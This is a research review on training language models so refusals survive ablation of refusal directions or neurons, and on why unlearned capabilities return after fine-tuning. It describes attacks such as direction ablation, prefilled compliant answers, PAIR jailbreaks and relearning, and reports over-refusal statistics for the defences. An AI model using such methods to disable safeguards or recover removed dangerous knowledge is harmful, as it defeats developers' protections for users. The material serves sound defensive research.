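Training can make a model keep refusing after an edit that would disable refusals in an ordinary model. The main technique disables the existing refusal mechanism during training, rewards the model for refusing anyway, and repeats this until refusals no longer depend on that mechanism. In models with up to 14 billion parameters, this works well against the kinds of damage used in training. The evidence that the new refusal pathways fail independently is much weaker, and there is little reason to expect them to survive further training on harmful examples.

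Once a model refuses reliably, ordinary safety training does little to create a second mechanism for refusal. If the model already begins a refusal with probability 0.99, the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, is about 0.01, so further examples hardly change the parameters. If a researcher ablates the refusal direction and the probability falls to 0.05, the loss on the same example rises to about 3. Training with the direction still ablated then changes the parameters a lot, and the loss can fall only if the model learns to refuse without using that direction. Once the researcher restores it, the model should have two ways of refusing, unless training has dismantled the first.

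### Removing every direction found so far

Coalson and Hong do this in ten rounds, each with three steps.

1. They find a direction that controls refusal. The average difference between the model's activity on harmful and harmless prompts gives a starting point. An optimiser then adjusts it until adding the direction causes refusals and ablating it stops them.
2. They remove this direction and all the earlier ones. If q₁ to qₖ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far, every vector h in the residual stream becomes h − (q₁·h)q₁ − … − (qₖ·h)qₖ. They do this at every layer and token, but only on harmful prompts.
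3. They train the handicapped model on 5,000 harmful prompts, using refusals that the original model wrote. Alongside these they train on 4,700 harmless prompts with nothing removed, and penalise any change from the original model's behaviour.

The penalty in the third step is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Without it, a model could learn to refuse everything. If the original model gives each possible next token probability p and the new model gives it probability q, the penalty is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens. It is zero when the models agree, and about 0.23 if the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new model gives them 0.6 and 0.4.

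Coalson and Hong tested five models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families against six kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get round refusals. Some use role-play or persuasion, some add a meaningless string of characters chosen by an optimiser, and others scramble the word order. On average, the jailbreaks succeeded 28.4 per cent of the time against the original models and 1.6 per cent against the retrained ones. The retrained models still complied with 88.5 per cent of harmless prompts.

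Practice with missing directions helps against prompts even though prompts leave the parameters unchanged. This may be because a prompt can suppress activity along a refusal direction, as an experiment on Gemma2-9B suggests. The experiment used a version of the model trained on examples in which a harmful answer begins and then gives way to a refusal. Scrambling the word order still succeeded 82 per cent of the time against this version, and reduced activity along its refusal direction by 96.4 per cent. Restoring that activity stopped the attack from working altogether, while adding a random vector of the same size left its success rate at 80 per cent.

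### How many pathways did this create?

To find out whether removing all the earlier directions mattered, Coalson and Hong also trained a version of Llama-3-8B with only the newest direction removed in each round. Both versions ended up with several directions that could cause refusals. In each, five of the ten cut compliance with harmless requests below 80 per cent when added individually. But when the researchers ablated all ten directions together, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0 to 1 per cent in the main version and from 0 to 97 per cent in the other.

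So a direction that can trigger a refusal is not necessarily a backup. Coalson and Hong suggest that the second version could keep reusing directions from earlier rounds, which left refusals concentrated in fewer features.

In the tenth round, training itself removes all ten directions, so the 1 per cent result largely measures whether the model can do on new prompts what it practised in training. It shows that the model can refuse without those directions, but not that the main version has ten spares. A second test ablates the strongest direction found by a fresh search of the finished model. Llama-3-8B then answered 17 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 93 per cent for the original model, and the three other models tested this way answered no more than 1.5 per cent. Together, these tests are good evidence of functional redundancy on plainly worded requests.

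However, there are probably fewer than ten working pathways. In Llama-3-8B, directions six to ten were barely active on any prompts. Coalson and Hong propose that the later rounds may have produced refusals through nonlinear steps that no single direction captures, but they have not identified any such steps. In Gemma2-2B, the success rate of jailbreaks stopped falling at the seventh round.

The pathways also share weaknesses. The jailbreaks reduced activity along all five active directions of Llama-3-8B at once, by between 10 and 58 per cent. That was rarely enough to prevent a refusal, but five independent safeguards would not all weaken under the same prompt. When the researchers wrote the first 5 to 25 tokens of a compliant answer for the same model, it went on to give a harmful answer 83.5 to 87.5 per cent of the time. Several refusal directions are of little use if they all act mainly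 at the start of an answer. The same attack succeeded at most 5.5 per cent of the time on the Gemma and Qwen models.

### Switching neurons off and restoring them

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, apply the same idea to neurons. They first give the model pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and find the 1 per cent of neurons in each layer that respond most differently. They switch these off and search again, for five rounds in all.

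The training then starts with only the most important of these neurons switched off. It uses 1,000 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and shifts probability from the rejected answers to the preferred ones. Every 200 steps the researchers switch off another group, until the model has to refuse without any of the neurons it originally relied on. The parameters of the switched-off neurons stay frozen, so switching the neurons back on at the end restores the old mechanism alongside whatever new one has formed.

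The table shows results before and after this training. The columns for edits show a grader's scores for each answer, from 0 for a refusal or useless answer to 1 for a specific and convincing harmful one.

| Model | Neurons removed, 5 rounds | Neurons removed, 15 rounds (after training) | Refusal direction ablated | Reworded harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
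| Gemma-2 2B | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.80 → 0.08 | 42% → 13% | 2% → 4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.81 → 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.75 → 0.05 | 48% → 18% | 5% → 1% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.74 → 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.57 → 0.30 | 53% → 33% | 4% → 4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79 → 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.70 → 0.09 | 69% → 27% | 3% → 1% |

The attacker in the first two columns searches for important neurons in the *retrained* model, so the protection doesn't depend on the attacker using an outdated list. The improvement against direction ablation is more impressive because the training never ablated a direction. A different method of finding neurons still did considerable damage in two models, with scores of 0.37 in Llama-3.2 and 0.44 in Qwen3.

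Dashtbani and Dmitrienko call the 15-round test adaptive, although the attacker only removes more neurons by the same method. By the end, the attacker has removed 15 per cent of the neurons searched, and the scores are still far below those of the original models. A stronger test would combine neuron removal with direction ablation, or design a new search around the way the model was trained.

Switching off the important neurons accounts for only part of the benefit. In Gemma-2 2B, preference training while gradually switching them off lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.23. The same training with every neuron left on lowered it to 0.52, about two fifths of the full improvement. Switching off random neurons gave 0.50, and switching off all the important ones at the start gave 0.38. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko reason that switching them all off at once leaves a damaged model with little refusal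 behaviour to build on.

The cost to other abilities was small. Across four general tests of knowledge and reasoning, no model lost more than 3.7 percentage points.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko search for the refusal neurons once, before training. *NeuronGuard* (2026) describes a version that repeats the search during training and switches off the neurons that have taken over refusals. *No Single Neuron of Failure* (2026) combines switching off targeted neurons with dropout. When attackers removed the refusal neurons in Qwen2.5-7B and searched again, they found that new groups had taken over.

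A short calculation explains why dropout spreads refusals out. Suppose neurons contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to the refusal score. Dropout switches each off with probability p and scales up the rest to keep the average score unchanged. The score's variance is then

p/(1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …).

The loss is convex, so an unusually low score raises it more than an equally high score lowers it. Variance in the score therefore raises the average loss. With dropout, this variance is proportional to the sum of the squares of the neurons' contributions. That sum is 16 if one neuron contributes the whole score of 4, but 0.16 if a hundred neurons contribute 0.04 each, so training with dropout favours spreading the score across many neurons. This doesn't guarantee redundancy, because all hundred neurons might still write to the same direction.

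### Random ablation, adversarial training and longer refusals

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced an earlier method, DeepRefusal, in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. They find one refusal direction before training, then remove it at random layers and tokens while training the model to refuse. Their preferred setting removes it at about a quarter of layer and token positions. They also train on examples in which a harmful answer has already begun and the model has to break it off. Adding these examples cut the success rate of attacks that start a harmful answer for the model from 83.7 per cent to 0.4 per cent in Llama-3-8B.

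Xie and colleagues also tried recalculating the direction during training, but the estimates were unstable and ablation still worked 75.8 per cent of the time. Coalson and Hong succeeded with a direction that changed during training, perhaps because they also kept all the earlier directions disabled.

In latent adversarial training, an optimiser looks for small changes to the model's internal activity that would make it behave badly, and the model trains to behave well despite them. The training doesn't target a known refusal mechanism. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) found that it concentrated refusal in Llama-2-7B rather than spreading it out. The two main directions accounted for about 74 per cent of the variance between harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 54 per cent in the ordinary model. When Abbas and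 colleagues ablated each model's own refusal direction, the model with latent adversarial training refused 16.9 per cent of harmful requests and the ordinary one 20.4 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. A model trained against changes to its input vectors instead of its internal activity refused 38.1 per cent.

Results for latent adversarial training in Llama-3-8B vary widely. After researchers ablated a refusal direction, harmful requests succeeded 91 per cent of the time in Xie and colleagues' test, 51.5 per cent in Coalson and Hong's, and 6.8 per cent in Muhamed, Diab and Smith's *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026). The three teams estimated the direction and graded the answers differently, and they may have used different versions of the trained model. The version with the 6.8 per cent result also refused most harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so part of its apparent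 robustness came from refusing too much.

Comparisons within one study are therefore more useful. The next table shows Coalson and Hong's results as percentages. The results for jailbreaks and harmless prompts are averages over five models, and those for ablation are averages over four. The harmless prompts come from XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer program.

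| Extra training | Jailbreaks that succeed | Harmful requests answered after ablation of one direction | Harmless XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4 | 75.4 | 92.4 |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.6 | 2.5 | 79.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1 | 22.4 | 61.2 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 11.8 | 59.6 |
| Adversarial training on input vectors | 4.5 | 5.5 | 46.4 |

Fail-closed alignment and latent adversarial training do not differ significantly in how well they resist jailbreaks (p = 0.051). Fail-closed alignment has a clearer advantage in how many harmless prompts the model still answers and in how well refusals survive ablation.

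Another approach changes only the wording of refusals. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, trained three small models to begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain the ethical reason. When a single direction was ablated, these models refused 91 to 97 per cent of harmful requests, while the original models refused 14 to 21 per cent. This fits Labunets's finding that varied refusal openings make a single direction a less effective target.

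It is less clear that these longer refusals are redundant. The grader in this experiment sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so an answer that gave a harmless overview and then stopped would presumably count as safe, even if the model had lost its ability to refuse. Ablation also damaged the retrained models more than the originals. In Llama-2-7B, 11 per cent of answers became incoherent and the score on a general knowledge test fell from 46.4 to 41.8. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals had become entangled with the model's other abilities. Entanglement is useful because an attack on refusal then damages those abilities too, but it can arise without a second pathway.

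### A model can survive ablation without a spare

A failed ablation doesn't necessarily mean that refusal is redundant. Muhamed and colleagues built a defence designed to make the existing refusal direction harder to find, not to create a second way of refusing. They repurpose as few as one neuron in each targeted layer. When the neuron detects activity along the refusal direction, it writes a much larger signal along an unrelated direction. An attacker who compares harmful with harmless prompts finds mostly this decoy and removes it, leaving the real refusal direction almost untouched. In Llama-3-8B, the defence cut the success rate of standard ablation from 85.1 to 1.8 per cent.

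Attackers can respond by repeating the search while keeping everything they have already found ablated. After up to eight searches, the decoy defence failed as much as 65 per cent of the time. Muhamed and colleagues also tried this on three defences that, unlike the decoy defence, retrain the model, and their failure rates reached 58, 60 and 75 per cent. The 60 per cent was for ReFAT, which trains a model to refuse with a single refusal direction ablated. The comparison did not include Fail-closed alignment or Addition by Subtraction. The 17 per cent that Coalson and Hong report for Llama-3-8B comes from one new search, so it may understate what a persistent attacker could do.

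A model can also lack a single weak direction without special training. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons in text before answering, Reblitz-Richardson found that the best direction taken from the end of the prompt coherently reversed only 4 per cent of refusals. Another direction, averaged over the model's reasoning, stopped 88 per cent of them, but only by making the output incoherent. Refusals in this model may be redundant, or they may be spread out in a way that one direction doesn't capture. Coalson and Hong tested only models that don't reason before answering, and warn that reasoning models may refuse through different mechanisms.

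### Over-refusal

Training models to keep refusing after damage often makes them refuse more harmless requests, though how many more depends heavily on the method. In DeepRefusal, Xie and colleagues varied how often they ablated the refusal direction. Llama-3-8B refused 20 per cent of harmless test prompts with no ablation, 28.5 per cent at their preferred setting and 49.5 per cent when they ablated the direction everywhere.

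The 88.5 per cent compliance reported for fail-closed alignment is an average of two tests. After the training, the models answered 97.5 per cent of ordinary requests but only 79.6 per cent of the XSTest prompts, which are safe questions that sound dangerous. The training raised their refusal rate on such questions from one in thirteen to about one in five. Llama-2-7B, which was already overcautious, went from answering 72 per cent of these questions to 46 per cent.

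Developers can limit unnecessary refusals by training on harmless prompts as well. When Coalson and Hong trained Gemma2-2B without the KL penalty, jailbreaks almost never worked, but the model complied with only 40.8 per cent of harmless prompts. With a strong penalty, it complied with 94.5 per cent, and jailbreaks succeeded 1.8 per cent of the time.

Addition by Subtraction seems to avoid the problem, as none of its models refused more than 4 per cent of harmless prompts. However, both teams took some of their harmless training prompts from XSTest and tested on others from the same set, so the models had been trained on very similar questions. They could refuse other safe questions more often, such as a nurse's question about lethal doses.

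### Further training can still remove the refusals

An attacker who can ablate a direction has access to the model's parameters, and can usually train the model too. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko place attacks that use training outside their threat model, and Xie and colleagues also exclude them. This omission is serious for any model whose parameters are public. Arditi and colleagues confirmed in 2024 that a small amount of training on harmful answers disables refusals in Llama-3-8B about as effectively as ablation.

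Having several refusal pathways may not help much against training that targets refusal, because such training can defeat them all at once, as a common-cause failure. If the refusal score is the sum of three contributions, a + b + c, training that lowers the score pushes equally on all three and weakens them together, without anyone having to locate them. Training can also leave every pathway intact and raise the score for complying until it exceeds the refusal score.

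Making a model resist harmful training doesn't make it resist ablation. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that ablation succeeded 80 and 76 per cent of the time on two models that developers had hardened against such training, not much less than the 93 per cent for an ordinary model. Adding simulated ablation to the ordinary model's training lowered the success rate to 49 per cent.

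### Do all the pathways depend on recognising harm?

A model has to recognise that a request is harmful before it can refuse it. If every refusal pathway relies on the same internal signal for this recognition, adding more pathways after it still leaves a single point of failure. The training methods might well produce this arrangement. In the earlier OLMo-3 evidence, suppressing the refusal direction barely affected the model's moral judgement, so its recognition of harm probably survives as well. The easiest way for training to then restore refusals may be to send the same signal along a new pathway.

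The longer refusals provide some evidence that recognising a harmful prompt and refusing it are separate. Abu Shairah and colleagues measured how far apart the models' internal states for harmful and harmless prompts remained after ablation, and argue that their models still refuse because this gap stays larger. But in Llama-2-7B the ordinary model kept the larger gap, 83 compared with 61 for the model trained on longer refusals, and it had mostly stopped refusing. It could still distinguish the two kinds of prompt without acting on the difference.

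Jailbreaks that disguise a request test recognition more directly. In the PAIR attack, a second language model keeps rewriting a harmful request until the target answers. Muhamed and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 30 to 44 per cent of the time against each of the six retrained versions of Llama-3-8B they tested, including several that resisted ablation well. In Addition by Subtraction, Qwen3 still answered 58 per cent of harmful requests falsely presented as having a harmless purpose.

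Fail-closed alignment did better. PAIR succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time in any of the five models. Coalson and Hong suggest that learning more refusal features may broaden what a model treats as harmful. If so, the extra rounds of training improve recognition of harm as well as the steps that follow it. But their version of PAIR seems to have been much weaker than the one Muhamed and colleagues used. It succeeded 5.5 per cent of the time against latent adversarial training in Llama-3-8B, whereas Muhamed and colleagues report 34.6 per cent. Coalson and Hong also found that when PAIR succeeded, the model had failed to detect the harm in the disguised request.

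To settle the question, researchers would have to suppress a model's recognition of harm separately and see whether any refusals remain. Neither Coalson and Hong nor Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report doing this.

### Honesty and other dispositions

All of these experiments concern refusals. The nearest result for honesty is a side effect: Addition by Subtraction raised scores by 9 to 14 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. But a higher score doesn't show that the model has a second way of being truthful. To show that, researchers would have to disable whatever normally makes it truthful and check whether it still is. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko suggest extending their method to particular capabilities, but leave this to future work.

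The method may be harder to apply to honesty than to refusal. The method needs a way to disable the behaviour and a training signal that rewards the model when the behaviour returns. Refusal meets both requirements, because a single direction often controls it and a grader can recognise a refusal from the text alone. A grader can't recognise a lie without also knowing what the model believes.

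## Why do removed capabilities come back?

Refusals can fail, so a developer may also want to remove the dangerous capability itself. Retraining a model from scratch without the unwanted material is expensive, so researchers have developed unlearning methods that change the finished model instead. Unlearned models often appear to lack the capability, but a little further training usually brings it back, mainly because most methods suppress the capability while leaving much of what produces it in the parameters. This can happen even when the capability has only one pathway, so a quick return is not in itself evidence of redundancy.

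### How unlearning works

Most methods need a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. The most direct approach runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the loss rises instead of falling. One such method, gradient difference, minimises

−L(forget) + L(retain),

where L is the average loss on each set. The model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text and stays good at the rest.

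In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used this method to try to remove Korean from a small model trained on English and Korean. The loss on Korean rose from 3.5 to 35.1, while that on English rose only from 4.9 to 5.1. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of ln 256,000, or about 12.5, so the edited model predicted Korean far worse than chance. A variant called maximum entropy, which trains the model towards equal probabilities, raised the loss on Korean to 12.4.

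Another family of methods disrupts the model's internal activity. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks a random direction and trains the model so that unwanted text pushes the activity of certain layers towards it. The training also keeps activity on the retain set close to what it was before. Later layers then receive little useful information when the unwanted topic comes up.

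Preference methods train the model to favour one answer over another. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make models prefer "I don't know" to the correct answer. If p is a probability in the model being trained and p₀ the same probability in the original, the loss for each question is

−ln σ(β [ln(p(don't know)/p₀(don't know)) − ln(p(correct)/p₀(correct))]),

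where σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and β sets the strength. Suppose β is 0.1 and "I don't know" becomes a hundred times more likely while the correct answer keeps its old probability. The loss still falls, from 0.69 to 0.49. The model can make progress on this objective without losing anything it knew.

Some newer methods are more selective about what they suppress. *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reproduce its own predictions except at the most informative words of a text, such as names and dates, where it makes the memorised word less likely. The ordinary words in the same text serve as the retain set, the data used to preserve the model's other abilities.

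### Retraining on some facts to recover others

The usual way to test unlearning is to fine-tune the model on some of the forget set and see how quickly the capability returns. This relearning test is flawed because training on a missing fact teaches the model that fact again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this flaw by retraining on some facts and testing on others.

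Under a strict definition, unlearning has fully removed a fact only if the unlearned parameters and the answer have zero mutual information, meaning that the parameters carry no information about the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning has fully removed that fact, the parameters should be the same, apart from chance variation, as they would have been if the year had been 1949.

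To estimate how much information was left after unlearning, Deeb and Roger chose facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century. They split the facts into five groups of 157 and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all five. Then they retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. If accuracy on the fifth group rises sharply, those answers must have survived the unlearning, because the retraining can't have taught them.

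The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, it was at least 88 per cent for each method tested: gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. If the original model scores 80 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent means the unlearned model scores about 70 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four options. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25 per cent, retraining recovered many of the years it was meant to forget.

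They also checked the test on a model in which they knew the information was still present. They taught a model invented birthdays while changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them while changing only the second half, so the first half still contained everything it had learned. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, but retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83 per cent.

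The test can miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not recover the rest. A high recovery rate is therefore strong evidence that the knowledge survived, but a low rate is weaker evidence that it was removed. The test also requires independent facts, so it doesn't suit skills such as programming.

### Three explanations for a quick return

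People sometimes explain the return of a capability by calling it redundant, but that word can cover three different situations.

| Why the capability returns | What the edit left behind | Evidence for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| It was only suppressed | The original pathway, with its effect blocked | The capability returns without any training on the missing material |
| Another pathway remained | A separate way to produce the same answer | The answer is still available by a route that does not use the disabled one |
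| It is quick to learn | General skills and related knowledge | A model that never had the capability learns it equally fast |

Only the middle row describes functional redundancy. What a developer should do next depends on which row applies. Looking for more pathways won't help if the edit never disabled the original one, and no edit to the capability itself can stop a capable model from learning something new.

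### Evidence of suppression

Training a model on unrelated text can show whether a capability that returns had only been suppressed or was relearned. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on ordinary web pages and tested them on biology questions. In most cases, 100 training steps fully restored the original performance. Ordinary web pages are a poor way to teach specialised biology in so few steps, and the researchers concluded that unlearning had produced something like a filter on harmful questions.

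*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of model. One had learned dual-use biology and then gone through circuit breaking, which trains the model's internal activity on harmful text to lie at right angles to its original direction. The other, the control, had never seen most of that biology, because the researchers had filtered it out of the training data. When they fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text, the protection from circuit breaking quickly wore off, but the filtered model's scores on the dangerous material didn't improve. The Wikipedia text had therefore not taught the missing biology, so the first model must have kept its knowledge of it through circuit breaking.

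Xiang and colleagues recovered knowledge without retraining the unlearned model. They taught models facts about 200 invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, then used DPO to make them forget two of the authors. To find out what the unlearning had changed, they made a copy of the model forget different authors and recorded how its internal activity shifted. This gave them a direction at each layer that contained none of the facts they wanted to recover. Subtracting these directions from the unlearned model's activity at a few middle or late layers restored about 50 per cent of the lost knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and 90 per cent in Gemma2-9B. Random directions had a much smaller effect.

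This closely resembles the removal of refusals by suppressing one direction, perhaps partly because a model trained to say "I don't know" is learning something very like a refusal. Xiang and colleagues showed that the facts were still in the model after unlearning. However, they tuned the strength of the intervention on those same facts, so their figures estimate the worst case. Their method also needs the model from before the unlearning, which an outside attacker may not have.

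Their measurements of internal activity fit this explanation. When given the same question before and after unlearning, the model showed similar activity in the early and middle layers. The activity differed mostly in the later layers, where the model turns what it has retrieved into words. Xiang and colleagues caution that similar activity does not prove that a model is retrieving the same fact.

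### Other routes to the same fact

A model might forget a fact in one language and still give it in another. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, tested this with a version of the TOFU benchmark in five languages. A model passes if a statistical test cannot distinguish its answers from those of a model that never learned the facts. After unlearning in English, Llama 3 passed in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. Unlearning in Hindi worked in Hindi but often not in the other languages. A model that fails this test retains a trace of the facts but would not necessarily answer correctly.

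In other experiments, Lizzo and Heck found that the parameters involved consist of a large part that all the languages share and a smaller part specific to each. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, while removing a language's own part mainly affected that language. The languages therefore seem to reach the fact through separate branches that depend on one shared component, rather than through complete pathways of their own. A developer who can find that component has far fewer components to remove than the number of languages suggests.

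Xiang and colleagues found further evidence that languages share internal steps. A model that had learned the facts in Turkish scored 99 per cent on them in Turkish but only 11 per cent in English. Yet unlearning them in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Another model, which had learned the facts in English, scored 61 points higher on German questions when told to answer in English. It had evidently retrieved the right fact from the German question but had trouble expressing it in German. But the sharing has limits. When a model had learned the facts in Chinese, unlearning them in English left its Chinese score unchanged on average, at 82 per cent.

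*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) reports that earlier studies often found forgetting across languages to be incomplete, uneven and asymmetric. If a model still recalls a fact in one language after an edit meant to remove it, a separate pathway may have survived, or the edit may have suppressed a shared pathway only for certain wordings. To tell which, researchers would have to disable the components the model uses to recall the fact in that language and check whether it loses the fact in other languages too.

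Deduction is a clearer case of a second pathway. If a model unlearns that Anna is Ben's aunt but still knows that Anna is Clara's sister and that Clara is Ben's mother, it can deduce the missing fact. This is functional redundancy, because direct recall and deduction are separate pathways to the same answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as deeply unlearned only if the model can no longer deduce it. Deeply unlearning one family relationship could require removing more than ten facts. The paper tested four methods on four models and 55 target facts, and no method reached 80 per cent on both the depth of the unlearning and accuracy on the facts the model was supposed to keep.

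### Identical outputs, different parameters

Most unlearning research aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues tested whether achieving this would be enough to stop a removed capability from coming back. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. For comparison, they trained a new network with random parameters to imitate the oracle in the same way.

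All three models now seemed equally poor at Korean. Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned each of them on Korean text for 500 steps, trying ten learning rates and keeping the attacker's best result at each point in training. The model that had originally learned Korean relearned it quickly, while the new network learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened in a second experiment, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills and the models kept addition and subtraction.

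This design solves the problem of re-teaching differently from Deeb and Roger's. It trains all three models on the same re-teaching data, so any of them can learn from it, and only faster learning counts as evidence of something left over. Since the oracle had the same kind of English training, general language skill can't explain the difference in speed. The experiment can't show whether the leftover structure is a suppressed pathway, an unused alternative or a collection of useful intermediate steps.

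So much can survive the imitation because the training compares the two models' outputs, and its corrections shrink as the difference between them approaches zero. Any structure in the parameters that no longer affects the outputs therefore gets almost no correction. The new network starts without such structure, and training on the oracle's outputs does not push it to develop any.

### Distilling an unlearned model

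Developers rarely have an oracle, since making one means filtering all the data and training from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore tried using an ordinary unlearned model instead, with the unwanted capability suppressed by a standard method. They then trained a randomly initialised network to imitate that model's outputs. This technique is called distillation, and developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models.

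The distilled models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data. Their resistance still depended partly on how well the original unlearning had worked. In the arithmetic experiment, the starting model solved about 87 per cent of problems in both the wanted and the unwanted skills. After unlearning with maximum entropy, it solved 80 per cent in the wanted skills and about 1 per cent in the unwanted ones. After unlearning with RMU, it solved 62 and 7 per cent, and distilling from that model gave weaker protection against relearning.

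Distilling into a new network costs about as much as the original training. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it. Each parameter θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, β sets the size of the noise and α sets how much of the old value to give up. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, for example, a parameter of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus 0.06 times the noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the undamaged unlearned model until it recovers at least 95 per cent of that model's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once.

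More damage makes the unlearning more robust but takes longer to repair. Lee and colleagues measure robustness on a scale where 0 is the unlearned model before the damage and 1 is a model trained on filtered data. If a relearning attack brings the unlearned model to 80 per cent on the unwanted skill, the filtered-data model to 20 per cent and the repaired model to 35 per cent, the repaired model's robustness is (80 − 35)/(80 − 20) = 0.75. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the computing used, and even a damage level of α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For multiplication and division, useful gains began only at about α = 0.55.

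At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 per cent as much compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it, and this may be the more important advantage.

UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a model that Lee and colleagues had not trained themselves. They tested it using questions about biology and cyber-security that serve as a proxy for knowledge about weapons. UNDO consistently slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88 per cent lower on a general knowledge test, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015 per cent of its original training data. That is plausible, but the experiment does not show whether a full repair would restore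 the model's general knowledge without also restoring the knowledge they had tried to remove.

### What real absence looks like

O'Brien and colleagues trained models that lacked dangerous knowledge from the start. They built a list of terms from 24,453 scientific documents on biological threats and removed any training document that contained at least two of the terms, which excluded about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. A more selective version sent flagged documents to a small classifier, which cleared some for use late in training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology.

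The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The models remained substantially resistant throughout this training, which was more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. But tampering directly with the models' internal activity was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, though not when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues think the attack may have taught the models tricks for multiple choice. Choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original version of the test.

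A model that lacks certain facts can still use them if they are in the prompt. The filtered models did well on 1,000 questions about biological threats when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. Filtering out one topic doesn't remove the general ability to understand text. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and put the answer in the prompt.

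General ability can also help a model quickly learn forbidden facts it never knew. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, trained a 2-billion-parameter model on TOFU but left out 20 authors. They applied standard unlearning methods to a few facts about these authors, then fine-tuned the model on other facts about them. A score for how much of each answer the model could reproduce then rose from 0.112 to 0.326 for one preference method and from 0.032 to 0.257 for RMU. A researcher who saw only the rising score might have mistaken this new learning for the return of hidden knowledge, so relearning tests need a model that never had the capability for comparison.

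### Pruned concepts form again elsewhere

Training can also rebuild a capability after researchers delete the components that produced it. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) took small models trained to label names of people, places and organisations. They ranked the neurons by how strongly they responded to place names and set the weights of the top half to zero. In DistilBERT, the labelling score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, on a scale where 1 is perfect. After two more passes through the training data, it had risen to 0.915.

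Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of the neurons that responded strongly to place names, at 22 per cent. After retraining, its share was 9 per cent, and a layer two steps earlier had the largest share, at 20 per cent. The neurons that came to represent place names tended to be ones that had already represented something similar. For example, one that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" also began to respond to "Maltese" and "Damascus".

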